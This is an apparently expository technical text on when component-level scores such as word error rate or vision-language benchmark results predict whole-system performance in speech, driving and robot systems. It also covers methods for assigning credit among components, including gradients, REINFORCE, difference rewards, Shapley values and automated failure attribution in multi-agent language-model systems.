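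Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a training loss for model-based reinforcement learning. Besides the predictive model, their systems learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state of a simulated robot. The most direct approach would be to train the model on $(g\cdot e)^2$, where $e$ is the model's prediction error and $g$ is the gradient of the value function. But an error at right angles to $g$ adds nothing to this loss however large it is, and the approximation behind the loss holds only for small errors. Voelcker and colleagues therefore multiplied the error in each dimension by the value function's sensitivity to that dimension, squared the results and added them up, so that errors in different dimensions could not cancel.

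The new loss performed about as well as a leading existing method on standard simulated robots, and better when the model was small or the robot's state included irrelevant measurements. This fits the stereo example, in which the choice of loss mattered because the network could not get everything right. A model with enough capacity to predict everything accurately benefits less from a loss that emphasizes what is important.

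Driving research has examples of both direction and sensitivity. If the disparity model estimates 9 pixels instead of 10, it places an object 4.4 metres too far away, and if it estimates 11, it places the object 3.6 metres too close. The disparity errors are the same size, but the first could make the car brake too late, while the second would probably make it brake early. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two predicted positions for a truck. Both score the same on standard accuracy measures, but one leaves the nearest part of the truck uncovered.

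Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, quantified such a difference in a simulated head-on encounter. They compared two equally inaccurate forecasts of another vehicle's path, one veering into the path of the car making the prediction and the other veering away from it. They used the gradient of a planning cost, learned from examples of collision avoidance, to estimate how strongly each forecast would affect the car's plans. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the car's path and 0.21 for the other.

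Many perception errors have little effect on driving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each missed or imaginary object. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. Error counts could also mislead. On one dataset, CenterPoint reported more imaginary cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking. These are calculations from recorded data, with no planning component to react to the errors, and Kaul and colleagues present them as a way to find errors worth investigating rather than as a test of safety.

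Liao and colleagues tested whether penalizing the more dangerous detection errors more heavily would reduce collisions. They added a term to the detection loss of SparseDrive, a driving model that learns to detect objects and plan a path together. The new term gave more weight to the side of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the standard detection score fell from 52.43 to 51.46, while the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. This is the reverse of a self-defeating improvement, since the component got worse by its usual measure while the system got better at avoiding collisions. The standard score does not always fall, however. When they used the same idea to fine-tune two separate detectors, the detectors' standard scores rose as well.

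## How well do component scores predict results in speech systems and robots?

Liao and colleagues changed a detector's loss to reduce collisions. Engineers more often choose the component that scores best on a standard test and expect it to make the best system. Speech recognition is a good case for checking that expectation because researchers have compared its standard score with whole-system results for more than twenty years. Robots that run on vision-language models are a newer case.

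### What word error rate counts

A speech recogniser turns a recording into a transcript, and its usual score is the *word error rate*. A program lines up the transcript with a correct one using as few edits as possible. It then counts the words that the recogniser replaced ($S$), left out ($D$) or added ($I$), and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript ($N$):

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

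Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. Suppose a doctor says "Do not take the tablets." The transcript "Do not take tablets" has one error in five words, a rate of 20%, and the patient would still understand it. The transcript "Do take the tablets" has the same rate but reverses the instruction.

Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, criticised word error rate because it measures whether a transcript is literally correct, while a system that acts on speech usually needs the meaning. They proposed a score that compares the meaning of the recogniser's transcript with that of the reference transcript. This should help, but it still measures the recogniser's output rather than the task result, and the same change in meaning may ruin one task and leave another unaffected.

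An average word error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, point out that a rate of 9% on a message of eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one whole sentence missing. They tested eleven recognisers on dictated messages. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same rate on messages read in a quiet room (7.4% and 7.3%). On whispered messages the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, mainly because Zoom's recogniser left out 28% of the words. A team that compared the two only on the quiet-room messages would have missed this difference. One person read all these messages and whispered only 16 of them, but recordings of 107 other speakers showed a similar split. Zoom's was one of four recognisers that lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six others lost under 2%.

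### Worse transcripts, better results

Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, studied a system for spoken questions about air travel. A recogniser transcribed each question, and a second component classified it as one of six kinds of request and picked out details, called *slots*, such as the departure city.

The recogniser combined an acoustic model, which scored how well a sequence of words matched the sound, with a language model, which scored how probable the sequence was. Wang and colleagues changed only the language model. The usual one was trained on 5,798 sentences to predict each word from the two before it. They replaced it with the system's own model for extracting meaning, which was trained on about 1,700 sentences labelled with their meanings and had built-in grammars for things like dates and city names.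 They compared the two language models on a fast commercial recogniser, then on a slower one with an acoustic model trained on recordings of this kind.

| Recogniser | Language model | Word errors | Wrong request type | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Usual | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Meaning-based | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Slower | Usual | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Slower | Meaning-based | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
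| None (correct transcripts) | None | 0% | 2.3% | 5.1% |

With the commercial recogniser, the meaning-based model produced nearly 50% more word errors than the usual language model, but the system interpreted more of the questions correctly. Many of the extra errors were in words that didn't affect the interpretation. For example, with the meaning-based model, the recogniser transcribed "a flight that flies from Memphis" as "a flight the flights from Memphis", which still identifies Memphis as the departure city. With the usual language model, it transcribed that question perfectly, but in another question it transcribed "Alaska airlines" as "last the airlines", which no longer identifies the airline.

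On the slower recogniser, the meaning-based model's slot advantage shrank to 0.2 points, too little to mean much on 469 test sentences, but its advantage in identifying the type of request remained. The model was also impractical at the time, since the slower recogniser took 1,200 times the length of a recording to process it, compared with 1.5 times with the usual model.

The table also shows that word error rate was a fair guide when the recogniser got better at matching sounds to words. With either language model, moving to the slower recogniser reduced word errors, slot errors and wrong request types. Word error rate was misleading only when the language model changed, because the two language models made different kinds of mistakes.

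A much smaller change can have the same effect. In *Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric for Speech Recognizer Training*, He, Deng and Acero (2011) used a speech recogniser followed by a translation component to translate a recorded English lecture into Chinese. They varied only how much weight the recogniser gave to its language model. The word error rate was lowest, at 19.6%, when the weight was 12. It rose to 24.5% at a weight of 18, but the translations scored 1.2 points higher on BLEU, which measures overlap with human text.

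The extra weight made the recogniser favour fluent English over the exact words. The lecturer said "I didn't ever really wanna do this". One transcript correctly had "wanna", and another had "want to", which counts as two errors. The translation component was trained on formal text, where "want to" is common, so it translated the "want to" transcript correctly and the accurate one badly. A translation component trained on conversation might have reversed the result. This is another example of entanglement, because the best transcript depends on which component translates it.

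The lecture lasted 31 minutes and had a single speaker, so the best weight would probably differ for other recordings. But the gain does not seem to come only from choosing the weight on the test recording. In a separate test, He and colleagues tuned the recogniser's three weights on half of the lecture and translated the other half, then swapped the halves. Tuning for BLEU instead of word error rate raised the BLEU score from 33.8 to 34.8, and also tuning the translation component's weights raised it to 35.2.

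### When a language model reads the transcript

Current systems often pass the transcript to a large language model, which can sometimes guess what the speaker meant. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, measured how much this helps. They converted 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech and added increasing amounts of noise. A recogniser transcribed each question, and a language model answered it using a written passage that contained the answer. They counted transcription errors per character because word boundaries in Korean are ambiguous.

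On clean speech, the character error rate was 3.2%, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.3% of the questions exactly right. With moderate noise, the error rate more than doubled to 6.9%, but accuracy fell only to 70.5%. With the loudest noise, the error rate was 49.8% and accuracy was 45.6%.

Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.6 points for each point of character error at both moderate and severe noise, so the results do not support a threshold below which errors are harmless. The doubling of the character error rate had little effect because it added fewer than four points. Character error rate therefore predicted average accuracy well in this experiment, which varied the noise but not the recogniser. Three other language models lost similar proportions of their scores, so a stronger model did not make up for a bad transcript.

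However, the average was a poor guide to individual questions. Many Korean words contain single-character syllables with their own meaning, so one wrong character can change the meaning of a question. In one example, a recognition error turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about that of the "first dynasty". Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, and Qwen2.5-7B answered only 53.4% of those questions correctly. Jung and Choi do not report how the model did on the same questions with correct text, so some of them may have been harder to begin with.

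Telling the language models that the transcript might contain errors did not help. It changed the two largest models' scores by less than a point and lowered one smaller model's accuracy by 3.5 points. A warning cannot restore a word, such as "Qing", that is missing from the question. Such a loss is an example of what Wu and colleagues call upstream error.

Some models take audio directly instead of a transcript. Jung and Choi tested one that uses nearly the same language model, and it did better at every noise level, by 10 points at the loudest. But avoiding transcription errors cannot account for all of its advantage, because it scored 76.1% on clean speech, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.9% when given the correct written questions.

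In a Telugu experiment, by contrast, giving a model the audio directly worked better than giving it one speech recogniser's transcripts but worse than giving it another's. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,001 spoken quiz questions and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer them without a passage to consult. On a five-point correctness scale, the model's answers averaged 3.63 from correct text, 3.40 and 3.09 from the two recognisers' transcripts, and 3.28 from the audio.

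About 30% of the words in the better transcripts were still wrong. Compared with correct text, these transcripts led to worse answers for 11.9% of questions and better ones for 4.8%, and left the score unchanged for the rest. Most errors were harmless, but a few changed the question's meaning. For example, when someone asked what causes ringworm, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one. The transcript meant something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?", and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

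### Between models and between questions

Improving a model's transcription may not improve its score on another task, even if models that transcribe better also tend to score higher on that task. Data in *PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) show why. The researchers used 16 Persian tasks to test models that take audio directly. One task was transcription, so they could compare each model's word error rate with its other scores.

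Across five models, those that transcribed speech more accurately also did better on tasks that depend on the words. The correlation between word errors and task scores was −0.99 for identifying what a speaker wants and −0.76 for multiple-choice questions on subjects such as literature, mathematics and logic. (A correlation of −1 means that scores fall in a straight line as word errors rise, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) The link was much weaker for tasks such as judging a speaker's emotion or age. Five models are very few for calculating a correlation, but the pattern is plausible.

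Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues then tested whether each model tended to fail on the recordings it transcribed badly. Within models, the correlation was −0.29 for translation into English, −0.15 for identifying what the speaker wants, and −0.04, practically zero, for the multiple-choice questions. The strong link across models probably arose because a generally better model is better at both transcription and reasoning.

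The models still had trouble with the spoken multiple-choice questions. The strongest open model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, answered 40% of them correctly from audio and 59% from text. Averaged over the five models, adding the written question to the audio raised accuracy by 10 points on recordings that a model transcribed well and by 12 points on those it transcribed badly. Listening therefore made the questions harder in some way that word error rate did not measure.

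For some tasks, a speech recogniser could reach a word error rate of zero and still discard most of what a downstream component needs. Persian poems follow rhythmic patterns of long and short syllables, called metres, but written Persian omits short vowels. Qwen3-Omni-30B identified a poem's metre 20% of the time from a recitation and only 10% of the time from text, which is no better than guessing.

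### Better transcripts, worse name-finding

The component after the recogniser can also make the recogniser's score misleading. Pasad (2025), in the doctoral thesis *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn*, compared two ways to find names, places, organisations and quantities in recordings of the European Parliament. In one, a recogniser produced a transcript and a text model marked these items in it. In the other, a single model trained end to end turned the recording into marked text. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses items or marks text it should not.

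With only 15 hours of labelled recordings, the two-part system scored 72.0 and the single model 68.1. Pasad then added 100 hours of unlabelled recordings. Using them to improve the two-part system's recogniser raised that system's score to 73.8. The two-part system also labelled the new recordings automatically as training data for the single model, which then scored 76.5.

The two-part system still produced better transcripts, including of the names, but it lost because it marked too much text as names. It marked phrases that were not names about 1.5 times as often as the single model did, and it was 3.5 to 4 times as likely to mark too long a phrase, even when it had transcribed the name correctly. The text model seems to be at fault, since it made these mistakes even more often when it read correct transcripts, so a better recogniser could not have prevented them.

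In the same thesis, word error rate was a good guide to the narrower choice of which recogniser to use with a given text model. Pasad connected many ready-made recognisers to the same text model, and those with lower word error rates consistently led to better name-finding. The link was looser for the related task of finding when in the recording someone says a name, since word error rate measures errors in the transcript's words and ignores their timing. The recognisers with the fewest word errors still did best on this task, but the overall correlation across different designs was not high. It was much higher among recognisers of the same design.

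### From answering questions to moving an arm

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Its *vision encoder* turns an image into lists of numbers, called features, and its language model processes these together with the words of the prompt. A *vision-language-action model* extends this to movement. It receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the carrot", and outputs the next few movements of a robot's arm and gripper.

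Early systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA divided movements into numbered steps and had the vision-language model output them like words. Many later systems add an *action module*, which uses the model's internal features to produce continuous movements. Engineers can't check these features for errors by reading them, as they could with a transcript or caption, so they tend to judge the vision-language model by general abilities, such as answering questions about images.

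Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested whether those abilities predict control. They turned nine vision-language models into robot controllers in the same way. They added one learned input after the image and the instruction, and a small network that converts the model's features at that position into a series of movements. The new parts made up less than 1% of each system. They trained every system to imitate recorded demonstrations, using the action errors to update both the vision-language model and the new parts. They withheld the robot's joint positions so that each system had to rely on the camera.

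The experiments used three simulated tests. In Calvin, the robot attempts sequences of five tasks in a scene whose colours differ from those in training, and the score is the average number of tasks it completes per sequence. For SimplerEnv, the model is trained on recordings of a real robot and tested in simulation, with 24 attempts at each of four tasks. Libero-Long has ten longer tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

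| Vision-language model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.096 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.142 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.506 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.406 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.856 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.943 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.057 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
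| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.035 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.075 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

General question-answering scores had a correlation of 0.84 with success on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-Long. With only nine models, neither negative correlation can be distinguished from zero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, had the highest score on SimplerEnv, and Qwen3-VL-30B, by far the largest, had the lowest.

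The Calvin correlation is less impressive than it looks because much of it comes from the gap between the six Qwen models, which all scored above 3.8, and the other three, which scored 3.5 or less. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model did best. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate the general ability of Kosmos-2 and the PaliGemma models from a few specialised tests, so those three models' positions on the scale are uncertain.

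The SimplerEnv ranking needs similar caution, because Kosmos-2 came first because of one task. It succeeded in 58 of 96 attempts overall, while Qwen3-VL-30B came last with 43. Kosmos-2 stacked one cube on another in 7 of 24 attempts, and no Qwen model managed this. On the other three tasks alone, Kosmos-2 would rank fifth. It specialises in linking words to places in an image, which may help with stacking, but nobody has tested this. Qwen3-VL-30B would come last even without the stacking task, so the finding that size and general ability did not help on SimplerEnv does not depend on that task.

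The small action module probably did not limit the better vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues also trained π0, a robot model that combines PaliGemma-1 with a larger and more elaborate action module. π0 scored 3.509 on Calvin, nearly identical to PaliGemma-1 with the small module, though it did somewhat better on the other two tests.

### Teaching the skills a robot seems to need

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B extra training in skills that might help a robot more than answering general questions about images, such as pointing to objects or judging distances. The training improved those skills but did not raise the model's Calvin score after it was turned into a controller. The score was 3.856 without the extra training. Training on 1.4 million pointing examples improved pointing by about 20%, and the Calvin score was 3.783. Training on spatial questions improved spatial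 reasoning by about 15%, and the score was 3.847. Training on questions about recorded robot movements improved results on similar questions by 60%, and the score was 3.760.

They tried seven kinds of extra training on two models, and none raised the Calvin score. The score fell by only 0.01 to 0.18 tasks, and some of these drops may be due to chance. The lack of any gain is more informative, because Calvin is the one test on which generally better models had made better controllers. As with transcription and reasoning in Persian, a correlation across models did not mean that raising one score would raise the other.

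The two jobs seem to diverge in the vision encoder. When Zhang and colleagues froze it during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's Calvin score fell from 3.856 to 2.855 and PaliGemma-1's fell from 3.506 to 0.495. Having fewer parameters to train does not explain the drop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a frozen encoder still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the entire 3B model, and scored only 2.823. Freezing the part that represents words made little difference.

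Zhang and colleagues tested whether the encoders, which had learned from photographs, just needed time to adjust to simulated scenes. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict a robot's movements from real photographs, then froze its encoder and trained the model as a controller. The frozen-encoder controller scored 27.6 on SimplerEnv without the extra prediction step, 28.0 when that step trained only the language model, and 45.7 when it trained the encoder too. The encoder saw no simulated images in that step, so the gain cannot come from adjusting to them.

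Zhang and colleagues conclude that features suited to answering questions lack the fine detail that control requires. The experiment supports this, but the encoder might have benefited simply from seeing the robot and its surroundings, because the photographs came from the same recordings that the controller later trained on. Training the encoder on ordinary questions about the same photographs would have separated the two explanations. The step also has limited practical value. When the encoder was allowed to learn during robot training, the success rate was 56.3% without the step and 59.4% with it, a difference of about three attempts in 96.

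A robot controller still needs a vision-language model that has learned a great deal about images and language. When Zhang and colleagues started from random parameters instead of a trained model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 1.381 on Calvin instead of 3.856, and PaliGemma-1 scored 14.5 on SimplerEnv instead of 55.3. Among models that have learned this much, however, a better question-answering score is little help in choosing one. All these results come from simulation, and the models might rank differently on physical robots.

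### When a component's score is a usable guide

A component's score is most useful for comparing versions that make the same kinds of mistakes in different numbers. Adding noise to the Korean questions and improving the acoustic model in the air-travel system both mainly changed the number of recognition errors, and each system's results changed accordingly. Very large differences in score are also informative, such as the difference between a trained vision-language model and an untrained one.

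A component's score is a much less reliable predictor when the components being compared learned from different objectives or data, because each may be accurate about different things. A slightly better score is then weak evidence that a component will work better in the full system, especially if the test leaves out conditions that users will encounter, such as whispered speech. The score also can't be used to judge how well a component handles information the test doesn't measure, such as the rhythm of a poem.

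Before improving a component, engineers can estimate how much the change could help by correcting the component's output, as Nushi and colleagues did with the captioner. In the Korean experiment, correct text raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clean speech only from 72.3% to 72.9%, so a better recogniser would have barely helped there, but under the loudest noise correct text raised accuracy by 27 points. In the air-travel system, correct transcripts would have roughly halved the slot errors. The estimate is not a strict limit, because a wrong transcript occasionally works better than a correct one, as "want to" did for the lecture.

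Engineers cannot run this check on a robot's vision encoder, because nobody knows what the correct features would be. They have to train a controller on each candidate encoder and count how often the controller completes its task.

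## How can credit for an outcome be divided among the parts?

A robot's success rate on a task measures the performance of its whole controller, but does not show which component to change, or how. Working out how much each component contributed to an outcome is called *credit assignment*. The methods engineers can use depend on what passes between the components and on whether they can rerun the system with one component replaced.

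### Passing the loss back through the chain

Suppose an upstream component turns an input $x$ into $y=f_1(x;\theta_1)$, and a downstream component turns $y$ into the final output $z=f_2(y;\theta_2)$, on which engineers compute a loss $L$. If every step is differentiable, meaning that a small change in one quantity produces a proportionate change in the next, the chain rule of calculus gives a gradient for each component:

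$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_2}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta_2},\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial\theta_1}.$$

The upstream gradient includes $\partial z/\partial y$, the rate at which the final output $z$ changes with the interface value $y$, so it accounts for the sensitivity that squared error on $y$ ignores. The formula also doesn't require a correct value of $y$, so engineers can use it to train components where none is known, such as a robot's vision encoder.

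Suppose $y=\theta_1x$, $z=\theta_2y$ and $L=\tfrac12(z-t)^2$, with input $x=2$, correct final output $t=4$, $\theta_1=3$ and $\theta_2=0.5$. Then $y=6$, $z=3$, the loss is 0.5 and $\partial L/\partial z=-1$. The gradient for the downstream parameter $\theta_2$ is −1 × 6 = −6, and the gradient for the upstream parameter $\theta_1$ is −1 × 0.5 × 2 = −1. Both are negative, so raising either parameter slightly would lower the loss. Raising $\theta_2$ by 0.12 and $\theta_1$ by 0.02, in proportion to their gradients, lowers the loss to about 0.03.

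These gradients do not mean that the downstream component was six times as much to blame, because their sizes depend on the units of the parameters, and each describes only the effect of a small change to one component while the other stays fixed. If $\theta_2$ were zero, the upstream component would receive no gradient, however poor its output. Gradients can be used to improve the components, but comparing their contributions requires a different calculation.

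### Sampling when the interface is made of words

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating these products. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that it works only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters. Written captions don't meet this condition, but the probability that the captioner writes a particular caption changes gradually with the captioner's parameters, and training can use that.

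Let $p(m;\theta)$ be the probability that the captioner writes message $m$ about a photograph, and let $R$ be the score of the answer that follows. The *score-function estimator*, also known as REINFORCE, uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(m;\theta)\big].$$

We can see why it holds by first setting $b$ to zero. The expected score is then $\sum_m p(m;\theta)\,R(m)$, where $R(m)$ is the average score after message $m$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_m R(m)\,\nabla_\theta p(m;\theta)$. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, this is the average of $R\,\nabla\log p$ over the captions the captioner writes. Engineers can estimate it by sampling captions, running the rest of the system on each one and recording the scores. They need no gradient from the language model, so the method works even when the model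 is available only through a paid service. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) gives the intuition that training makes samples that led to a lower loss more probable.

The *baseline* $b$ is a number that does not depend on the sampled message, usually an estimate of the average score. Subtracting it changes how noisy the gradient estimates are but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all messages sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. If every score is positive and there is no baseline, each update raises the probability of the sampled caption, and good captions differ from bad ones only in the size of the increase. With the average score as the baseline, captions that score below average become less probable.

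Suppose the captioner mentions a restaurant sign with probability 0.2, and the language model answers correctly only when it does. The expected score equals this probability, so the true gradient with respect to it is 1. Without a baseline, a caption that mentions the sign gives an estimate of 5 and any other caption gives 0. With a baseline of 0.2, the estimates are 4 and 0.25. Both pairs average 1, since one caption in five mentions the sign, but the baseline reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1.5. Even then, it would take an average over 225 samples to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1.

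The problem is worse with real captions, because a caption of twenty words receives one score, and the same $R-b$ multiplies the gradient for every word, including words that had no effect on the answer. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. A gradient that passes through the interface is usually less noisy, so engineers generally prefer it when they have the choice, but it can also be very noisy if tiny changes in the interface have large, erratic effects. Engineers can also combine the two methods. In the photograph system, the language model could learn from an ordinary gradient on its answer, while the captioner learned from sampled scores.

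### Rerunning the system without a component

Another source of noise is the other components. If the language model makes an arithmetic slip that no caption could have prevented, the system's score is zero and the captioner's training lowers the probability of a perfectly good caption. The *difference reward* reduces this problem by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if one component had done something standard instead:

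$$D_k=R(a)-R(a_{-k},c_k).$$

Here $a$ is the list of all the components' outputs, $a_{-k}$ is that list without component $k$'s output, and $c_k$ is a default output for component $k$, such as an empty caption. If the language model would have failed with either caption, both terms are zero and the captioner gets no blame. The idea comes from Wolpert and Tumer, who studied large groups of simple learning agents. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life" reward, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. It describes the subtraction as removing some of the noise from the other agents' activity, which makes one agent's effect on the whole clearer.

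Component $k$ cannot change the second term of its difference reward, so anything it does to raise the reward raises the system's score by the same amount, which a local loss does not guarantee.

The method has two practical costs, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, set out to avoid. Each component needs an extra run of the system or a simulator, and someone has to choose the default. An empty caption, a random caption and last year's captioner would each give a different reward. Foerster and colleagues instead trained a *critic*, a model that estimates the eventual score from the situation $s$ and every agent's action. Writing $Q$ for the critic's estimate and $\pi_k$ for the probability that agent $k$ takes each of its possible actions, the credit for its actual action is

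$$A_k=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a')\,Q\big(s,(a_{-k},a')\big).$$

The subtracted sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, the critic's average predicted score if agent $k$ chose again and the other agents' actions stayed the same. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls a similar comparison the "aristocrat" utility, because it measures an agent's action against its average action. Foerster and colleagues tested the counterfactual baseline in simulated StarCraft battles, where each soldier was a separate agent that could see only its surroundings. Their method did significantly better on average than comparable methods. The credit is only as accurate as the critic, which has to estimate the results of actions that no agent took. A captioner also has vastly more possible captions than a soldier has actions, so its sum would have to be estimated from a sample.

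Researchers have since applied the idea to collaborating language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the team's score without an agent as that agent's baseline $b$ in the score-function estimator. It proves that the expected gradient stays correct as long as this score does not depend on what the agent wrote in the current run. In *Optimas*, Wu and colleagues hold one component's output fixed, run the later components several times, and train a local reward on the average scores. Choosing a good default is still a research problem, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes one that changes during training.

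### Dividing a gain between two components

Difference rewards are suitable for training, but they do not divide a total among the components. Suppose engineers measure how often a system succeeds when they replace its perception component, its language component, or both with simple defaults.

| Components in place | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Perception only | 0.2 |
| Language only | 0.3 |
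| Both | 0.7 |

Removing perception from the full system lowers success from 0.7 to 0.3, so its difference reward is 0.4. Removing language lowers success to 0.2, so its difference reward is 0.5. These add up to 0.9, but the two components together raise success by only 0.6. The sum is 0.3 too high because 0.3 of the gain appears only when both components are present, and each difference reward includes all of it.

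The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition, avoids this double counting. A component's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the components are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If perception comes first, it adds 0.1 and language then adds 0.5. If language comes first, it adds 0.2 and perception then adds 0.4. The average is 0.25 for perception and 0.35 for language. The contributions in each order add up to 0.6, so the averages do too.

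For a set $N$ of $K$ components, let $v(S)$ be the success rate when only the components in $S$ are in place and defaults fill the other positions. The Shapley value of component $k$ is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $k$. Calculating the credit exactly requires a success rate for every combination of components. There are 4 combinations for two components, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty, so engineers with large systems have to estimate the credit from a sample of orders.

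The difference reward measures how much the present system would lose if a component fell back to its default, so it helps in deciding which components need a backup. The Shapley value is useful for splitting a fixed amount, such as a bonus shared by the teams that built the components. Relying on difference rewards alone can be a mistake when components duplicate each other. If either of two components were enough to raise success to 0.7, each would have a difference reward of zero, even though removing both would reduce success to 0.1. Their Shapley values would be 0.3 each.

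The Shapley value, however, can be a bad training target. Suppose an update to perception raises the success rate with perception alone from 0.2 to 0.4, but lowers the success rate with both components from 0.7 to 0.6. Perception's Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.3 even though the full system has got worse. Its difference reward correctly falls, from 0.4 to 0.3.

Neither number predicts how much an upgrade would help. Language has the larger share in the example, but it may already be as good as it can be, while perception may have obvious faults. Hand-made repairs estimate the room for improvement more directly. Both numbers also depend on the defaults. If a better default for perception raised the language-only result from 0.3 to 0.5, perception's difference reward would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the perception component itself had not changed.

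### Finding the step that went wrong

When a system of several language-model agents fails at a task, its developers often want to know which agent made the decisive error and at which step. In *automated failure attribution*, a language model reads a log of what each agent wrote and did, and answers both questions. The decisive error is usually defined counterfactually, as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

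The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the responsible agent and step. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and average about 9 steps, while 58 come from a system that people designed and average about 29. In the original tests, the highest accuracy in identifying the responsible step was 25.5% on the shorter runs and 8.8% on the longer ones.

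Newer models do better without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, directly asked recent models which agent and step caused a failure. On longer runs, Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. These percentages appear to come from only 28 runs, so one run changes each percentage by nearly four points.

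Zheng and colleagues also found that small models held more information about the error than showed up in their answers. On the shorter runs, Qwen 7B correctly named the faulty step at most 14% of the time with any of three ways of asking. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations found it 48% of the time. The classifier learned from labelled failures, so it may have picked up patterns in where the labels fall as well as signs of the error itself. But Zheng and colleagues raised the model's own accuracy to 30% by feeding a signal from the parts of the network that attended to the faulty step into the parts that produced the answer.

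Other methods reconstruct how information moved between the agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build a graph showing which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious steps to their causes and effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, a second agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing that ranking with another, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The graph connects the three steps, and checking the comparison against the retrieved ranking shows that the error occurred at step 16. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs. The same model found it in 17.9% of runs when it read the whole log and answered directly, and in 43.5% with the best competing method.

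Knowing where information came from may not be enough to assign credit. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found that adding a dependency graph to the log had mixed effects on accuracy. Checking whether each agent had used its source faithfully then raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of runs where they tried it.

| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
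| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, shorter runs | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, longer runs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
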